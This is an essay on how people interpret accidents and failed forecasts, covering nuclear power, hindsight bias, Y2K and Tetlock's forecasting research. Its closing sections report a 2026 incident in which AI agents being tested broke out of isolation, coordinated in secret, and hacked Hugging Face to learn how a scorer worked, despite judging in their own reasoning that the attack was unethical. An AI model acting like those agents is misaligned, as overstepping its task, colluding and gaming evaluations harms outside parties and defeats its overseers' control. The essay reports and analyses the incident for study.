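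Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist avoided some of these problems by questioning the same Swiss residents about five months before Fukushima and again shortly after it. They reported in 2013 that acceptance of nuclear power and trust in it both fell. People who had been more trusting than others beforehand still were afterwards, and trust was strongly related to how people judged the risks and benefits of nuclear power both before and after the accident.

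The surveys after these disasters show less evidence of supporters and opponents moving in opposite directions than Plous's experiments do. Average attitudes became more negative in the British community, the Dutch sample and the Swiss one, and even supporters in Sheffield reported a slight move away from nuclear power. This may be because supporters can point to the containment and opponents to the breakdown after a contained accident, whereas supporters have very little to point to after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. If so, small accidents could be more divisive than large ones.

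### Motives, trusted sources and causal models

People may read the same accident differently because they want different conclusions, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. They may also trust different sources, or have different beliefs about what causes accidents and what stops them. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reviews both cognitive and motivational causes of bias and notes that some biases are compatible with good reasoning. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, emphasize that measuring bias requires a model of ideal reasoning. Without one, an experimenter who sees two groups disagree can't tell which group, if either, is reasoning badly.

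Motives are the hardest of these causes to isolate. A supporter who gives little credit to an alarming report may be protecting a cherished opinion, or may have good reason to think such reports are usually wrong. *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias* tries to separate these explanations by asking participants to rate how interesting a story would be to the readers of a city newspaper. Their ratings favoured stories that helped their own political side. People who are confident in their opinion have a reason to doubt evidence against it, but not to expect newspaper readers to find that evidence dull. This makes a motive more plausible, though participants may also have innocently assumed that readers shared their interests.

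Disputes over nuclear power provide more direct evidence about trust. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 students at a college near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents knew the same amount about nuclear power, but supporters were more inclined to believe what government and industry officials told them and to expect officials to protect the public. In *Local residents' attributions for nuclear decisions* (1989), 904 people in south-west England explained how the industry had chosen a site for a new power station. The more they favoured nuclear power, the less reliable they thought its opponents were as sources.

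Trust can divide people even if they care only about the truth. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of 30, 60 or 90 people who were trying to find out whether a claim was true. Everyone began undecided and received reports that were right somewhat more often than wrong. In some groups, people always trusted every source equally. In others, they judged a source by whether its reports agreed with what they already believed. Someone who hears that the Earth is flat, for instance, becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the speaker.

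This rule makes early luck matter, even though it sounds reasonable. A person who happens to receive several misleading reports at the start begins to distrust the accurate ones that follow. In the simulations, some groups ended up with some members more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and others equally sure that it was false. This never happened when people kept their trust fixed and did not talk to each other. Talking made it more common whether or not they adjusted their trust, and it was most common when they did both, especially in larger groups.

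A similar history could explain a dispute over an accident. An opponent who has come to distrust a plant's owner may think the owner would announce that "the safeguards worked" whether or not they had, so she learns nothing from the announcement. If she thinks the owner announces it only when there is something to hide, it should even alarm her. The same announcement will reassure a supporter who trusts the owner. Hahn and colleagues point out that two such people can respond in opposite directions to one source without either wanting a particular answer. But their simulations show only that trust *could* divide people in this way, and everyone in Plous's experiments read the same accounts, with no rival sources to choose between.

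People with different causal models can disagree without any distrust. The biologist and the director can agree on every fact in the accident report and still disagree about whether the next quarantine would hold. People may also differ in which facts they consider. *Construction of a nuclear power station in one's locality (1986)* found this among 290 residents of three villages that were possible sites for a power station. Supporters and opponents rated the drawbacks and benefits differently, and they also disagreed about which consequences were important.

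Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If changing the author's name on an account narrows the gap between supporters' and opponents' conclusions, trust was part of the cause. If the gap narrows among people who expected the same number of breakdowns from a safe plant, differences in causal models were part of it. If a gap remains after both changes but narrows when people can win money for accurate forecasts, that would suggest that motives contribute. The evidence so far suggests that trust and causal models could account for much of the disagreement, so people who read an accident in their own favour aren't necessarily deceiving themselves.

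### Disagreement about AI

Causal beliefs also seem to matter in the dispute over AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts.

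The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about its risks. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and expects people to have AI assistants that block attacks from other AI systems. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require enormously complex software to stay free of errors for a century or more, and that an existential risk allows no second chance. These positions resemble the two views of nuclear plants. LeCun could see a contained AI accident as evidence that countermeasures work, while Yampolskiy could see it as one of the errors that a safe system must never make.

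The study has limits as evidence about why people disagree. It covers what guests said in public, and the language models had to infer about a third of the causal premises, which speakers left unstated. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, so a guest's causal beliefs could themselves come from wishful thinking.

It also does not repeat Plous's experiment with AI as the subject, because the guests were not responding to identical accounts of an incident. To repeat it, researchers would ask optimists and pessimists to estimate the risk before and after reading the same description of an incident, such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They would also have to ask how many such attacks each person had expected, because otherwise they could not distinguish biased readers from readers with different causal models.

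### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy in 1984, using the capital punishment studies again. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. This did not help, presumably because people who judge evidence unevenly already think they are being fair. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Participants in that group did not favor the study that supported their view, and they did not report that their views had become more extreme.

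The instruction is easy to adapt to accidents. The laboratory's director could ask what he would have said if the quarantine had failed and the virus had spread through the town. If he would have called it a freak event that showed nothing about laboratory safety, he can't treat the quarantine's success as evidence that laboratories are safe. The biologist could ask whether a year without infections would have made her any less worried. Each could also imagine the same sequence of failures in a technology they feel differently about. A director who opposes nuclear power might notice that he would never accept "the last safeguard held" as a defense from a reactor operator.

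But one experiment used studies of capital punishment and the other used judgments of a stranger's personality, so they do not show how well the remedy works for accidents. The remedy is also meant to correct uneven standards, and some disagreements have other causes. Suppose a supporter expects breakdowns and an opponent thinks a safe plant never has them. Both could answer the question honestly, apply the same standard to both outcomes, and still draw opposite conclusions from a contained breakdown. They would do better to compare records of how often plants break down and how often the safeguards hold.

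## Hindsight, and disasters that precautions may have prevented

To learn from an accident, supporters and opponents have to remember how likely they thought it was beforehand. People who know how something turned out often overestimate how predictable it was, or how confidently they had predicted it, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. This bias can distort people's views of disasters that didn't happen as well as those that did.

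### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments on hindsight in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of roughly 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with a list of four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups were each told that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of the four read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

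Students who had read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Reading that the Gurkhas won also raised the average probability students gave a Gurkha victory, from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. Fischhoff used four events and repeated two of them with other students, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

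The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who really did not know it. In a third, 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an ending overestimated the other students' ratings of that outcome by 8.7 points.

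Changing an estimate after learning an outcome isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff accepts that someone who had studied several similar wars could learn from the result of another. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, explain that knowing an outcome helps with present and future decisions, but leads to error when people use it to judge what someone could have known earlier. The second and third experiments are therefore better evidence of error than the first, because the students were trying to estimate what someone would have thought without knowing the outcome, and they got it wrong.

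### "I said it would happen"

Roese and Vohs distinguish three parts of hindsight bias. *Memory distortion* is misremembering your own forecast ("I said it would happen"). *Inevitability* is the belief that the outcome had to happen, and *foreseeability* is the belief that you knew it would happen.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether he would meet Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their forecasts. The probabilities they recalled were too high for events they thought had happened and too low for events they thought had not.

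The sense of inevitability depends more on explanation. According to Roese and Vohs, the bias is greater when a better story connects the causes to the outcome, and even a surprising outcome can seem inevitable once people have explained the surprise. Accident investigators are employed to provide such stories. A report that leads from the broken fan to the loose mask to the sick technician could make the infection look inevitable, even if the same faults had hurt nobody in other laboratories.

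Whether people claim to have foreseen an outcome also depends on whether they had control over it. Some experiments have found that bad outcomes increase hindsight bias and others that they reduce it, and one explanation is that people protect their self-esteem. Someone who was in control when things went wrong prefers to think that nobody could have seen it coming, while a bystander can take credit for having known. After the laboratory accident, the director would have a motive to call the infection unforeseeable, and the biologist to say that she had foreseen it.

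The three parts don't always occur together. People who made forecasts about COVID-19 misremembered them two months later, but still rated the pandemic as unforeseeable and avoidable.

### Bound to happen and bound to be contained

The outcome of a partial disaster is an accident that stopped, so hindsight can make both the accident and its containment seem more predictable. Suppose that, before the year began, someone gave an accident that safeguards contain a probability of 25 per cent and one that escapes them 5 per cent. A contained accident then happens. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reporting an outcome roughly doubled its odds, which would turn 25 per cent into 40. If the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the person's memory changes as follows. (The starting figures are invented.)

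| | No accident | Contained accident | Uncontained accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the time | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Forecast as remembered | 56% | 40% | 4% |

This person now remembers putting the probability of an accident at 44 per cent instead of 30, and the chance of containing an accident, if one happened, at 91 per cent instead of 83. With this memory, a biologist could say that the accident was bound to happen, and a director could say that the safeguards were bound to hold. One of Fischhoff's events was a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and each of its four endings seemed more probable to the students who had read that ending. He did not test an accident like this one.

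The distortion also makes people learn less from an accident. In the earlier example of an imaginary technology, the supporter had given a stopped accident a probability of only 18 per cent. If he later remembers giving it 30 per cent, he will feel less surprised and see less need to change his mind. Fischhoff warns that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them will find little reason to revise the beliefs that misled them.

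### The size of the bias and what reduces it

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows an outcome would rate it as more predictable than about 65 per cent of people who don't know it would. In an earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, and called it small.

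Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful repeat of his second experiment in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists failures in 2024 and 2025, but both examined symptoms of depression as well, so they may come from the same project and count as only one. Hartmut Blank and colleagues, whom Rubin quotes in a newsletter on research methods, concluded in 2026 that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. They found no support for the idea that scientists who record their predictions before a study are less prone to it. There is good evidence that hindsight bias exists, but the bias is modest on average and some experiments do not find it.

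Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped Fischhoff's students. Expertise may not help either. The 1991 analysis found less bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 analysis found no such relation. Roese and Vohs think the most reliable remedy is to explain how a different outcome could have happened. In an experiment with physicians who knew a patient's final diagnosis, those who first gave a reason for each of the competing diagnoses still showed hindsight bias, but less of it.

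This remedy can backfire if people try to think of too many alternative explanations. Thinking of ten is usually much harder than thinking of two, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three. For a partial disaster, it makes sense to include at least one with a better outcome and one with a worse outcome. An inspector could describe how the laboratory's fan might have worked, so that nobody fell ill, and how the technician might have gone home before anyone noticed the broken tube.

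### The year-2000 computer problem

When a disaster doesn't follow a warning, hindsight can make it seem to have been unlikely all along. The *preparedness paradox* is that successful precautions make the danger look as if it had never existed. The year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is a common example.

The Year 2000 problem began in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, explains that programmers stored years as two digits to save space. They expected owners to replace the systems long before 2000. Many owners did not, and their software might treat the year 00 as 1900.

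Forecasts about Y2K ranged from a nuisance to the end of civilization. In 1998 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reported great concern about computers that controlled medical services, nuclear energy, defence and air travel. That June, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. By March 1999 his committee thought talk of the death of civilization was greatly exaggerated but the problem was "very real", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions*. The committee expected the most serious effects abroad, and Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* says it was particularly concerned about Russian nuclear power and missile systems.

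Governments and companies spent heavily on Y2K repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites an estimate of $100 billion for the United States, including about $8.5 billion spent by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion.

The date change caused hundreds of known faults but no major disruption. In the United States, it delayed some Medicare payments, led some credit card companies to bill customers twice, and impaired a spy satellite system. Elsewhere, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage and a nuclear power plant had faults that did not affect safety. The committee concluded that the effort was justified.

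Much of the public came to a different conclusion. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63 per cent said Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin also found that, of 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, more than 100 used it as an example of unfounded fear or referred to the boom in equipment sales it had caused. An Irish Times article, *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, asked whether Y2K had been the biggest con of all time.

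The fault in the software was real, so "hoax" is the wrong word. Even Quiggin, who thinks most of the money was wasted, believes consultants amplified an existing concern and made money from it, rather than inventing the scare. It is harder to tell whether repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

### Comparing the prepared with the unprepared

One way to distinguish a prevented disaster from a false alarm is to compare places that prepared extensively with places that prepared little. Both should have been fine if it was a false alarm, but the places that prepared little should have suffered if the danger was real and precautions removed it elsewhere.

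Suppose a prepared country had a 5 per cent chance of serious disruption if the danger was real, and an unprepared one had a 60 per cent chance. If it was a false alarm, every country had a 2 per cent chance. A quiet night in a prepared country then provides almost no evidence either way, because its probability is 95 per cent if the danger was real and 98 per cent if it was not. A quiet night in an unprepared country favours a false alarm by about 2.5 to 1, and quiet nights in five such countries, if independent, favour it by about 88 to 1.

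These figures assume that the five countries were unprepared. If they had done enough, without much notice, to cut their risk from 60 to 20 per cent, their five quiet nights would favour a false alarm by less than 3 to 1. (All these probabilities are invented.) Most of the dispute over Y2K is about which of these cases is closer to what happened.

Quiggin's main example is Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the problem was. Italian organizations repaired only critical systems, and did less than outside experts thought necessary. Countries in Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small American firms were also unprepared. None of these countries or firms had serious trouble. This puzzled some people who had managed repairs. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international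 Y2K group, said "we expected there to be some significant blowouts", in a press report that now appears as the Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

A comparison was also possible before 1 January 2000. Quiggin's Crooked Timber blog post *An echo of Y2K* (2009) points out that many organizations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and none had serious problems. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would come in 1999 and 65 per cent in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That is somewhat too confident, because seeing no failures is still reasonably compatible with an expected number of up to about three in 1999, which would imply five or six in 2000, still very far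 from a collapse.

Defenders of the repairs argue that the unprepared countries were better protected than they looked. The Senate committee noted that countries that started late could use the tools and experience of early starters, and that many organizations set their clocks back. International companies had repaired their foreign branches and pushed the host countries to prepare. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath*, an article defending the work, adds that large firms in Italy and Spain did not ignore the problem, though their governments were less publicly active.

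Quiggin replies that shared information would not have been enough if, as the warnings claimed, engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia did not save money by waiting, as Italy did. The second argument is weaker because somebody had to develop the tools before others could copy them, but it does suggest that fewer countries needed to spend the full amount.

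Another objection is that countries depended on computers to different degrees. The committee admitted that outsiders knew little about how automated other countries' power and telephone systems were. Lower dependence could explain why a very poor country had little trouble that night, but Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for Italy. He adds that, among countries with many computers, the standard account implied more trouble where the systems were older.

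The comparison also depends on countries admitting their failures. Senator Bennett said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to do so, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. His committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to an international centre, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Unreported failures can't show that the more dramatic forecasts were right, because a government can't easily hide a national power cut the way a company can hide a billing error.

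The comparison is therefore strong evidence against a general collapse, and fairly good evidence that the most expensive programmes bought little more safety than Italy's did. It doesn't show that repairs were unnecessary, since Italy repaired its critical systems too. In surveys before the date change, over 70 per cent of American companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults, almost none of which the public noticed. The faults occurred as forecast, but their effects were much less widespread than many people had feared.

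None of this shows that the spending was foolish when people decided on it. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery would fail. Tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Blaming officials for not knowing this in 1998 would be both hindsight bias and outcome bias. Quiggin's criticism of decisions made in 1999 is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because he published an article headed "Y2k bug may never bite" in September that year.

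The same test can show whether precautions prevent small accidents, but not whether they have prevented extinction. Researchers could compare infections between laboratories that replaced their fans and masks and laboratories that did not. But if a virus from a careless laboratory killed everyone, the people in careful laboratories would die too, leaving no prepared group to compare.

### Claiming a quiet outcome as a success

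The preparedness paradox can discredit a good forecast, but it can also protect a bad one, because any forecaster whose disaster doesn't happen can say that the warning prevented it. In *Y2K*, a later blog post, Quiggin recalls that "everyone claimed victory" on 1 January 2000, including the people who had led the repairs. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, suggested that serious social disruption could have occurred if media hype had not sped up the repairs.

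This may be true, but supporters of the repairs could have said it whether or not there had been any danger. Quiggin thinks they knew this beforehand. Anyone who argued for fixing systems only after they failed risked the blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if something went wrong, while those who argued for repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing did.

Better evidence would come from unrepaired systems. An engineer could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a bank's software and record what failed. This would show whether the repair had prevented an accounting error, such as miscalculated interest, or something much worse, such as a shutdown of the bank's payments. The tests of chips in late 1999 were evidence of this kind, and they suggested that the danger from chips had been tiny. Records of the faults that engineers found would also help if they included what each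 fault would have done.

A claim that precautions worked is also more credible if the places that prepared least suffered most, and if the forecaster had predicted this. The Senate committee predicted worse effects abroad, and later called the low level of disruption there "somewhat surprising". Its explanations may be correct, but it offered them only after the prediction had failed, so they need independent evidence. The case for prevention is stronger for the ozone layer, because scientists had measured the damage before governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused it.

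### Undoing an accident in the imagination

After an accident, people often imagine how it could have gone differently, which psychologists call mentally undoing it. In three studies, researchers found that people usually undo an accident by changing something a person did. This leads them to choose remedies that change people's behaviour rather than the equipment or the organization.

Roese and Vohs give a similar explanation for why people blame individuals. The first cause that comes to mind is usually someone's deliberate action, and people often stop looking there. Hindsight bias then makes the danger look obvious, so the person who missed it seems incompetent. In many experiments on legal decisions, this made jurors and others more punitive.

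Someone who hears about the laboratory accident might think that the technician would have lived if she had worn a mask that fitted. That may be true, but it suggests retraining the technicians, which would not repair the fan. Thinking this way can also strengthen hindsight bias. Imagining another outcome usually makes the real one seem less inevitable, but Roese and Vohs point out that it has the opposite effect when people imagine changing one prominent cause that seems to explain the whole event. An investigator can guard against this by imagining two or three different ways the accident could have been avoided, including at least one in which everybody behaves just as they did.

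Sometimes an individual is the problem. Retraining or replacing this technician makes sense if most others would have noticed the loose mask and refused to start work, but if most would have done as she did, her replacement will be in the same danger.

People can mentally undo a success in the same way, by imagining what would have happened without one capable person. Petrov has become known as the man who saved the world in 1983, so it is easy to forget that his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. The Senate committee attributed the quiet start to 2000 partly to shared information and contingency plans, but it also gave special recognition to five officials and politicians. A government that remembers mainly those five might look for similar people before the next warning and neglect the back-up procedures and the extra staff on standby that night.

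## Arguments people use to fit a disaster to their forecast

The people who led the Y2K repairs could say that their work had prevented a collapse, whether or not a collapse had ever been likely. Forecasters have several arguments like this for keeping a theory after a forecast based on it has failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls them *belief-system defences* in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book based on almost 20 years of asking experts to predict political and economic events. The experts typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

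### Seven defences

Suppose the biologist forecasts, with 90 per cent confidence, that someone at the laboratory will catch the altered virus within five years unless the laboratory replaces its equipment. Five years later, nobody has caught it. She could reply in any of the seven ways on Tetlock's list. (Her words are invented.)

| Defence | What she could say | What would make it fair |
|---|---|---|
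| Conditions not met | "They replaced the fans, so my forecast never applied." | She named the condition beforehand, and the new fans arrived early enough to matter |
| Outside shock | "A strike closed the laboratory for three years." | Her forecast did not already cover such interruptions |
| Almost right | "A tube broke last spring, and only luck kept the virus in." | Someone without a stake confirms how close it came |
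| Wrong only on timing | "It will happen next year." | She had a reason to expect a delay, and loses confidence as it grows |
| Too unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast accidents." | She gives up her other confident forecasts too |
| Unlikely outcome | "I said 90 per cent, not 100." | About nine in ten of her forecasts at that confidence come true |
| The right mistake | "Better a needless warning than a pandemic." | The precautions cost little compared with the danger |

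If the forecaster wrote her forecast down, anyone can check whether it included the condition about equipment. An outside shock is harder to judge, because a forecast about a laboratory over five years is partly a forecast about strikes, fires and budget cuts. If a strike had left untrained staff in charge and one of them had caught the virus, she would probably have said her forecast was correct. If so, she can't leave out the strike that closed the building when she judges the forecast.

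The timing defence gets weaker with each year that passes without the predicted event. Suppose a forecaster was 80 per cent confident of an infection within ten years, equally likely in each year, and gave a 20 per cent chance that there would never be one. After five years without an infection, she should put the chance of one in the remaining five at 67 per cent. After nine, she should put the chance of one in the last year at 29 per cent. If she is still 80 per cent confident at that point, she is presenting a new forecast as if it were the old one.

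The "right mistake" argument can defend a decision but not a belief. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1 per cent. Someone who recommends it when the chance is 5 per cent gives good advice, even though the disaster usually won't happen. But if she tells everyone the chance is 90 per cent, the low cost of the precaution does not make that figure more accurate. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock gives the example of an expert who wrongly predicted that a country had weapons of mass destruction, then said that overestimating them was better than underestimating them.

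### How often experts used them

Tetlock noticed these defences among political advisers on both the left and the right. According to a Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of one of his talks, liberals in the 1980s were sure that President Reagan was a dangerous idiot, conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, and both explained away what happened next. He heard the same defences from experts on the Iraq War, who said that what they predicted had almost happened or that they had made the right mistake.

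*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, reports that Tetlock's experts often defended their failed forecasts as "almost right" but rarely accepted that defence from others. This double standard is better evidence of bias than the defence itself. An expert who believes that small accidents often change the course of history should apply that belief to his opponents' failed forecasts too, and should admit that some of his own successes were nearly failures.

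Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas. The hedgehogs forecast less accurately. A simple comparison of forecasts with outcomes ignores any valid defences the hedgehogs might have, so Tetlock also tried scoring methods that gave credit for defences such as being almost right. The hedgehogs still scored worse, which suggests that their defences were not enough to explain their poor results.

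He also measured how far experts changed their minds when events surprised them. They had said beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own theory was right and how likely it was if a rival theory was right, so he could use Bayes' rule to calculate from their own estimates how far each of them should move. Foxes moved about 59 per cent of that amount and hedgehogs about 19 per cent. For example, an expert who is 80 per cent confident in a theory should drop to 50 per cent after an event he had called four times as likely under the rival theory. A typical fox would drop only to about 62 per cent and a typical hedgehog to about 74.

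Hedgehogs may find it easier to resist evidence because they have allies. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that they usually belong to political or theoretical movements, whose other members help them think of excuses. The same could be true on either side of the dispute over AI, since many people on both sides work or campaign with others who share their view.

### Believers after a failed prophecy

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known study of a movement whose forecast failed. Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, had announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers and waited with the group. When no saucer came, Martin reported a new message from space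 saying that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. People make the same argument when they credit the Y2K repairs for the uneventful start of 2000.

According to the book, the failure strengthened the group's belief and led it to seek converts, which it had previously avoided doing. Festinger explained this with his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. The followers had given up too much to admit they were wrong, and persuading others would help them feel they were right.

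Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that nearly the opposite happened. The group had been looking for converts well before December. Charles Laughead, one of its leading members, issued two press releases about the flood and lost his job as a university physician after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted, and the group stopped seeking converts and dissolved. The researchers had also interfered with the group. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership.

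Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly's view. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start seeking converts after its apocalypse failed to arrive, and a Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm. Failed predictions also reduced the Jehovah's Witnesses' efforts to win converts. Kelly thinks scholars have overestimated how often groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find and study. This is another observation selection effect. One influential review cited five groups as examples of survival. By Kelly's count, two fell apart immediately, a third lost many of its members, and nobody can establish what became of a fourth.

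Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs whom The Debrief interviewed, objects that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. He also thinks that flaws in this study weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. Kelly replies that belief in UFOs in general doesn't count, because the book's claim was about Martin's particular prophecy. Both can be right, because Martin gave up the dated forecast of a flood but kept beliefs that no date could refute. She went on receiving messages from space for years, and she suggested at one point that the promised rescue might have meant a spiritual uplifting.

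The book is therefore poor support for the common claim that a failed prediction makes believers more fervent. Anyone who cites it to show that AI pessimists or optimists will never change their minds needs other evidence. But when a forecaster admits a mistake, it is still worth checking how much of the theory the admission covers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could break into software. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

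*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack that gave them access to private database records. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of those active at the time joined anyway, though at least one refused.

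OpenAI's first account suggested that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but expected an automated scorer to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

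The attack ended in two stages. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, and guess that some outside process ended them unexpectedly. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, which was a safeguard that worked, but the earlier stop may have been luck.

OpenAI chose which period the investigators could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the more than a thousand very long transcripts, although they found those agents often unreliable. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents they were investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances.

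### Five reactions

Cotra, writing for herself rather than METR, gave the most alarmed of the prominent readings. She said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, which involved single agents that edited a test or looked up its answers (quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). She expected that within about six months agents would be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could later grow into a takeover. She also doubted that there would be another warning shot as clear as this one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also called the attack a warning shot, but it described "thousands" of collaborating agents, which overstates the number.

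In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026), the newsletter writer Tomas Pueyo asked a question that applies to every partial disaster: should people be more scared because an AI had done what pessimists feared, "Or safer knowing that we are still alive?" He was worried that the attack had gone unnoticed for days. He was reassured that the AI had cheated, since a really capable system would have solved the problems, and that it had only stolen, without killing or destroying anything. He wrote this before the investigators published their findings.

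The journalist Eoin Higgins thought the alarm was exaggerated. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he says that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames commentators for repeating stories that make AI companies' products sound powerful.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at near zero. Other sceptics regard warnings of extinction as marketing. According to The Nation, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", or spreading fear to convince investors that their models are powerful. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in 2023.

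Tetlock's list covers only some of these arguments, because not everyone who makes them has had a forecast fail. The rest fall into four groups: renaming the event, comparing it with something else, altering the forecast it is supposed to test, and questioning the motives of people who disagree.

### Misconfiguration, misuse or rogue agency

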